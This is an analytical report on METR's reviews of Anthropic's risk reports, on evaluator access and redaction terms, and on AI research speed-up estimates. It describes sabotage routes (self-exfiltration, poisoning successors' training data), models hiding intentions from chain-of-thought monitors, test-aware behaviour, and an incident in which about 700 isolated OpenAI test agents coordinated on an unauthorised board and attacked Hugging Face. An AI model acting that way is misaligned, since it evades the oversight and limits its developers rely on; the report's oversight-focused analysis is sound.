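Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that can do research by itself could speed up dangerous science, or help build more capable AI faster than anyone could check its safety. Anthropic focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated a model's ability there as an early sign of what it could do in other fields. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk in every field was very low.

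Anthropic's models already scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it could no longer use those tests to find what Opus 4.6 was unable to do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met this threshold.

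In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, and summaries of follow-up conversations with employees. It also drew on material from its earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage.

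The survey's most serious fault was probably its answer options. The lowest probability an employee could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all put it at 0.1%. A 40% chance that a model can replace junior researchers is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

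Five of the 16 had initially chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also followed up only the worrying answers, so the check would have missed anyone among the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

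One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR thought it would have been more accurate to report that fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

METR also thought that the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out (ASL-4, which the company reserves for more dangerous models), and the table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and because of them it doubts that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey. It considered the small number of participants a minor problem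 by comparison.

Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before AI could do, say, dangerous biology, though METR thought this was likely. Anthropic had also ruled out only the full automation of AI research. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster, with much the same risks as full automation.

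METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

That makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. Months of public use are good evidence about an old model, but a company doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a new one, and never gets it for a model used only in-house.

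Anthropic's response was fairly narrow. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March, a draft in April, and two versions of the review on 27 April. The original version covers the report as it then stood. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose that one participant never directly answered and would add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR removed the two complaints that these corrections would address and kept the other seven. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of its survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

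Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the critical review, but it let the review appear without redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its best tests could no longer measure its newest models.

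The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Crossing the threshold therefore has practical consequences even if the risk of a catastrophe is still low.

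Anthropic said publicly that it had not crossed the threshold. It said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

METR read a private version of the same report, along with a large amount of other internal data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

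The two versions of the report differed on how close the company was to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the wording and a calculation METR made from the private figures.

| Source | How much AI was speeding up research |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
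| METR's calculation | 1.97, from one of Anthropic's leading indicators |

The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. "Not yet" was also presumably Anthropic's best guess, because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2, and an official might have concluded that the threshold was still a year away. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

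A calculation with invented error margins shows how much the public wording left out. Suppose the error in the 1.97 estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above 2 would then be about 46%. If the estimate was too high and the curve should centre on 1.85, the chance would still be about 31%. With these odds, a company can reasonably say it has probably not crossed a threshold, but officials who have to prepare for the crossing would also need to know the odds.

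METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

METR's own claim was also cautious, since "plausible" is weaker than "probable". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that from her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, it "looks like" the company has already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But she was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, and a finding about October doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

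Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a long post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety framework. He did not address METR's complaint about the wording of the August report.

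McCandlish defended keeping the causes of the speed-up secret because other developers could copy them. That concern is reasonable for technical details, but it's hard to see what a competitor could copy from an admission that the true figure might be above 2. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and the admission is now public, so the company seems to have accepted by November that readers could see it. It could probably have disclosed it in August.

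Some of the report's weaknesses were visible without private access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He also points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its authority to request an external review of the report.

### Reviews that mostly agreed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports were more favorable. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself outside the company, or skewing decisions in a major government.

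In its summer 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its general reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes to harm.

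METR based its agreement on good evidence. It read the full report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It interviewed key employees and gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It also asked how Anthropic had checked how accurate its monitors were, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

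METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a model with bad intentions would have to work out its plans in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR replied that a model might act on simple bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything suspicious. It thought this unlikely for Opus 4, but the possibility made it slightly less confident in the conclusion.

METR also rejected one of Anthropic's smaller arguments, that the model's weakness against jailbreaks and similar attacks was a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the weakness showed almost nothing about the model's abilities, which seems right, since a capable model can be easy to trick.

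Anthropic changed much of the report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR thought the redactions were small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how its models differed, so readers could at least see what kind of evidence METR had used to judge them.

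The next sabotage report covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had more doubts than before. It was mainly concerned about Anthropic's tests for alignment risk, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than otherwise. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

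METR (2026) used Anthropic's material, its own measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon, and early results from unreleased tests. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The automated-research review two months later also based part of its case for low risk on what had happened after release.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a report covering a newer set of models. METR also reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, apparently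 referring to this review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In August, METR conducted an investigation at OpenAI into an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that agents it had been testing on hacking tasks were probably responsible.

On 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had therefore lost control of a large group of agents working together, which is more worrying than losing control of one.

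METR also looked at why the agents carried out the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A company that locked away the answer key might therefore still face the same behaviour. Motives are harder to establish than messages, and METR presented this conclusion less firmly than its counts.

OpenAI and Redwood Research published their own reports on the same day, and Fortune's account of the three reports gives the same approximate numbers. The investigation was therefore closer to an outside confirmation than a correction, but it was still useful because OpenAI had an interest in making the incident look small.

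### Facts, inferences and wording

METR's reviewers have mostly disputed inferences. The original version of the May review lists nine issues. METR classed eight as problems of "analytical rigor", meaning that the reasoning didn't properly support the claim. The ninth, the miscounted survey response, was about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR also found that the report's summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it privately.

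METR learned of the miscounted response from Anthropic. That is a sign of Anthropic's honesty, but a reviewer who works mostly from a company's documents is more likely to spot a bad inference than a false or missing fact.

The August report contained a more serious factual correction. Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, Anthropic's documents might not have revealed the gap, because the company did not know about it.

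Disputes over wording can be serious, though they look less so than disputes over evidence and are much easier to fix. Where a threshold triggers new duties, a few words can determine whether officials think a company is safely below the threshold or already at it. The August dispute was partly about wording. Anthropic's private estimate and METR's calculation were nearly the same, but readers of the public version could not see that.

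METR's rejection of an argument for low risk does not mean that the risk is high. In the May review, METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but for different reasons, and in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol it also relied on evidence from outside its own test. An official who reads only the conclusions will see repeated agreement and may miss that the company's own argument was weak. The reasons are more useful than the conclusions, particularly for judging whether the same argument would hold for a more capable model.

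These cases are also not a fair sample of the industry. Nearly all concern Anthropic, and all involve companies that chose to let METR in. A company that expects a bad review can refuse one. Anthropic could also have blocked publication of at least three of the reviews. METR's agreement with Anthropic doesn't show that an evaluator would agree with a company that keeps outsiders away.

Published reviews probably also understate how often reviewers and companies disagree, because companies fix some problems after seeing a draft. This improves the final report but removes the disagreement from the record. METR disclosed how many issues its October 2025 draft contained, so readers can see that the count fell from 23 to 12. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell whether a clean review means that the company's first draft was sound or that the evaluator had already persuaded it to make many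 changes.

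## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

A developer may be able to refuse an evaluator access, withdraw partway through, redact the report, or block its publication. Anthropic, for example, could have blocked at least three of METR's reviews but chose not to. Readers therefore need to know a review's terms as well as its findings to judge how far to trust it.

### Four powers over an evaluation

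In June 2026, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the check. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

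A company's right to block a report can shape the report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator writes knowing that the company could reject the text. If a company does block a report, the public may never learn that it existed.

A company that can only redact an evaluator's report can't stop its publication, but it can remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave the conclusion in. Readers then have to trust the evaluator. If the evaluator may mark redactions, readers can at least see where something was removed. Companies can also leave evidence out of their own reports without marking the omission. In the automated-research section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions in that section, and METR did not review whether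 it was right to leave this evidence out.

A company that can withdraw partway through an evaluation can see how it is going before deciding whether to stay. If the company refuses access, it doesn't need any of the other powers, because there are no findings to redact.

Companies can also give evaluators incomplete access. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October 2026, they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose. But if the team had kept to the two-day plan, it would have written its report from worse evidence, with no redactions to show readers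 that anything was missing.

An evaluator that gets nothing from a company can publish whatever it likes. DeepSeek had no say over METR's results on DeepSeek models, but METR could study only what DeepSeek had released.

### METR's terms since GPT-5

METR's terms improved considerably between August 2025 and October 2026.

| Engagement | The company's power | What METR could say about it |
|---|---|---|
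| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could redact it | What kinds of material OpenAI had removed, and that the conclusions were unaffected |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Anthropic redacted its own report and reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement | Whether the redactions to Anthropic's report were justified, without revealing their content |
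| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Each company could leave without notice, and could redact or anonymise its information, but could not veto the report | A general statement about redactions, with a note only where METR thought one highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but has no veto | What it thinks of the redactions and whether they were justified, without revealing their content |

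Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the GPT-5 redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong:

- additional details and the specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

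There is no particular reason to doubt him. But METR reached its conclusions after seeing the missing material, and outsiders who haven't seen it can't tell whether they would have concluded the same. The checklist, a list of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, is the most important of the three items. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with making METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

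METR published summaries of similar assurances when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. It had not verified the assurances and assumed they were true. One of them supported METR's view that OpenAI's models would probably stay below a 20-hour time horizon for the next six months. METR could publish only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions", so readers can't tell whether this was a detailed development plan or a brief assurance.

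The arrangement for Anthropic's pilot sabotage report was better in one respect, because Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. METR again used four criteria for the next sabotage report, in March 2026.

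The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure the rest of the text was intact. METR thought the only redacted details that mattered to its assessment were those comparing different models. These included estimates of "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these estimates private, although METR hadn't been able to verify them directly.

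METR also published the questions on Anthropic's assurance checklist but not the answers, though it did disclose what happened to one answer. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

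The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and it was discovered because someone outside the company could read it and ask a follow-up question. Other researchers might have asked different questions if they had seen the rest of the answers. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't read them, but it had done only one such interview before it published.

### Leaving without notice

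The Frontier Risk Report gave METR more editorial control. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public information that METR could use in the public version. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. The public report's main finding was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

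In exchange for this control, a company could leave before it approved the use of its information, and readers would not learn that it had left.

This could distort the results. Suppose ten companies join and four have serious problems. If two of those four leave when they see where the evaluation is heading, the share with serious problems falls from 40% to 25% (two of eight), even though every sentence about the remaining companies is true. Readers don't know that ten companies started, so they can't correct for the two that left.

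There is no evidence that any company left METR's exercise, for this reason or any other. If some had, the results would mainly look better than they should, since a company with good results has little reason to leave. This possibility therefore doesn't weaken the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, but it is a reason for caution about the report's more reassuring findings, at least as a description of the whole industry.

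METR could have published how many companies left, without naming them. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might have guessed which ones they were, and some companies might then have refused to join. Letting companies leave without public disclosure was probably a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but it would be harder to defend in an exercise that governments relied on every year.

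Readers also know little about the smaller redactions. METR reports that companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. It didn't flag each one, because it had decided to mention only redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, but nobody outside can check it.

### The October negotiations

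In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

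Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. These replies don't quite contradict the sources, because Anthropic's covers evaluators it had already worked with, and a company can have a lot of control over a report without approving all of it. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, such a clause can work much like a veto.

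The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar seems reasonable for individuals, but applied to whole organisations it would have stopped METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having employees watch would be more damaging, since it could undermine the private interviews METR wants.

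Evaluators had made their own demands in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for "full editorial control" and for openness about evaluators' methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

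METR also asked for timely publication in its own proposal of 14 October, according to Reuters's summary. This matters because a company that can't veto or redact a report may still be able to delay it. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that existed nearly four months earlier. Nothing indicates that Anthropic caused the delay, and careful work takes time, but a finding that a company is close to a threshold is much less useful to officials four months later.

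Evaluators also limit what their own staff may say. METR tells employees not to comment on AI companies using non-public information, and it refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". It also warns them against confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something, because that reveals information too. These rules are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also mean that an official can't expect to find out what METR left out of a report with a quick phone call.

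### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, as part of a system with three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it in October 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | No evaluator named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
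| Third | METR | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty's access and publication terms were still under discussion in mid-October.

In the upper two tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge redactions. Infobae quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a complaint from METR would be embarrassing. But METR can't restore the text, and the company doesn't have to submit the dispute to anyone else.

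The "narrow, predefined" categories are less clear. In CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early Reuters report, the permitted redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Later reports describe the same three as things METR's team can't see, so those categories alone would rarely give METR anything to redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names information about computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. Redacting that could affect a report much more, because computing power and training methods largely determine how fast a company's models improve. METR's November report on Anthropic was subject to a broader redaction right.

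Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator might well misread the evidence, but Anthropic could point out mistakes in a draft without having the power to block it, as companies did with the Frontier Risk Report. The first tier is also more important than its name suggests, because it includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic had to correct its own earlier assessment on that subject. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

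### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have different terms. Apollo's are the best documented. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, "including evidence behind our conclusions", but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's announcement as quoted by thezvi. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

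The ban on removing a finding just because it looks bad is welcome but hard to enforce. Most evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give confidentiality as its reason. Comparing its redactions of equally detailed evidence for favorable and unfavorable findings would be a useful check.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs showed it, but otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule protects readers from one employee's faulty memory. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what someone told Apollo, and in a small team it might quickly work out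 who.

The other agreements are more limited. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for about six weeks, can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms partly support their claim.

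### The case for publishing the evidence

Anthropic justifies embedded evaluators by saying that it can't make all of its safety information public, so it shows the information to evaluators, who share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. Companies would show evaluators less if they expected all of it to be published. This is probably the best general argument for redaction, at least while access is voluntary.

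Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to simply check companies' claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators instead to investigate important questions as scientists would, and to publish enough for other people to form their own views. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust them to get every difficult judgement right.

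She gives three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they currently do mainly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. And the public could judge the evaluators themselves. This is especially important while companies choose their own evaluators, since a lenient evaluator is much easier to spot if it has to show its evidence.

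Not every evaluator shares Cotra's doubts about checking claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes publicly reported assessments that try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo will test four of OpenAI's claims, including that its models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Cotra's complaint about vagueness doesn't apply very well to that claim, which is specific enough to be wrong. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact the evidence, so readers might get a clear verdict without being able to judge how Apollo reached it.

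Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. Even METR's Hugging Face report, which she considers a good example, left out the prompts and code the investigators used. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they stood by their findings. They said they had been wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident, and that this influenced what they wrote and redacted. Publishing more evidence would reduce the effect of such choices, because readers could compare the tone with the facts.

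### Which reasons also apply to a government?

Some of the reasons companies give for keeping information from the public are much weaker when the reader is a government that can keep secrets.

Customer data is the strongest case for secrecy. People who use a chatbot haven't agreed to let strangers read their conversations, and evaluators can usually describe a pattern of misuse without identifying anyone. The case for keeping conversations from governments may be even stronger, because a government can arrest or deport people for what they typed. Officials who need a particular user's records for an investigation should have to get a court order or something similar. But protecting customers' privacy doesn't justify withholding totals, such as how many accounts a company banned for asking about weapons.

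The risk of misuse justifies keeping some details from the public. An evaluator that finds a way past a company's monitoring shouldn't publish the method while it still works. Officials responsible for security are among the people who most need to know these details, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already given UK and US government testers sensitive information about their safeguards. But every extra copy is another target for thieves, and an intelligence agency might prefer to use a weakness rather than get it fixed. A company could reasonably insist on a secure reading room and a short list of named readers instead of refusing officials access.

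Trade secrets are harder to judge. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor could copy it from a few paragraphs. One person with experience of the companies told Reuters that the same details can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Companies that hope to go public at trillion-dollar valuations also have a strong incentive to define trade secrets broadly.

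Trade secrecy mostly justifies setting conditions on a government's access to information rather than refusing it. Bank supervisors routinely see confidential business information, and New York will have to restrict who reads the summaries that AI companies send it. Companies have more reason to hesitate if a government is also a major customer, an opponent in court, or a supporter of a foreign competitor. Anthropic, for example, might reasonably want a written limit on how an administration it has been suing could use its records. Officials seldom need the full technical details. They can ask whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor without learning how to build that design.

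The last reason is that publication could help rivals move faster. Unlike ordinary trade secrecy, this is partly a safety argument. If a laboratory found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the method could leave everyone with less time to prepare. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave roughly this reason for not explaining what was speeding up the company's work. As with the August estimate, it is a much better reason to withhold the method than to withhold the size of the effect. Cotra wants competitors to copy safety techniques, which is a reason to publish them.

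Most governments don't train frontier models, so telling a few officials about a speed-up in AI progress wouldn't directly make anyone faster. A government might leak the information or pass it to a favoured national company, which is a reason to share methods cautiously, especially with foreign governments. But officials need to know how fast AI is improving, and how confident the company is in its estimate, to decide whether new rules are urgent. They are also the people best placed to slow a race, so a company that fears one has a reason to share those figures with them.

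## What did Anthropic's redactions remove from METR's November 2026 report?

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether and by how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November, the same day as its review of the company's August risk report. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

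If AI helps to build better AI faster and faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the first part of the report, gives this as METR's reason for its assessment. Officials would have less time to react, because new laws and safeguards don't arrive sooner when a company's research speeds up.

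Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR's findings, is also the company's responsible scaling officer. His statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, says Anthropic started this work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The work is separate from the employee-like access METR received in October, under which Anthropic can require only limited redactions, as CNA reported.

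### What METR could see

The public version of the report contains only a summary of the data METR received, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description. thezvi quotes the summary at length. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what AI agents spent on them
- historical figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and on the computing power it used
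- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- the amount of code that staff merged, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- employee surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR calls its "pipeline of information" relatively narrow.

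METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believes to be the company's best-informed researchers on this subject. These employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's. Their help probably saved METR from many mistakes, but METR also learned how to interpret much of the evidence from people at the company it was assessing.

The report covers three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores. Inflated scores would make progress falsely appear to accelerate only if Anthropic inflated the newer models' scores more than the older ones'. That could happen by accident, for example if the company tested its newest models with better tools or a larger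 budget for each task.

### How 1.9 becomes two years in one

METR's main published number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything on it right.

An index of this kind gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. In its simplest form, it assumes that the share of a benchmark's tasks a model solves is

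1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty solves half the tasks. Easy benchmarks separate weak models from each other and hard ones separate strong models. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, statisticians can place all of them on one scale, including models that are years apart.

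METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It estimates that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to an Associated Press story on NewsBreak.

The index measures how fast scores are rising, so 1.9 does not mean the models are nearly twice as capable as they were a year ago. A point on the scale has no natural meaning, and 14 more points could matter far more for one kind of work than for another.

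### How firm is the benchmark estimate?

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficult the tasks within a benchmark are. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

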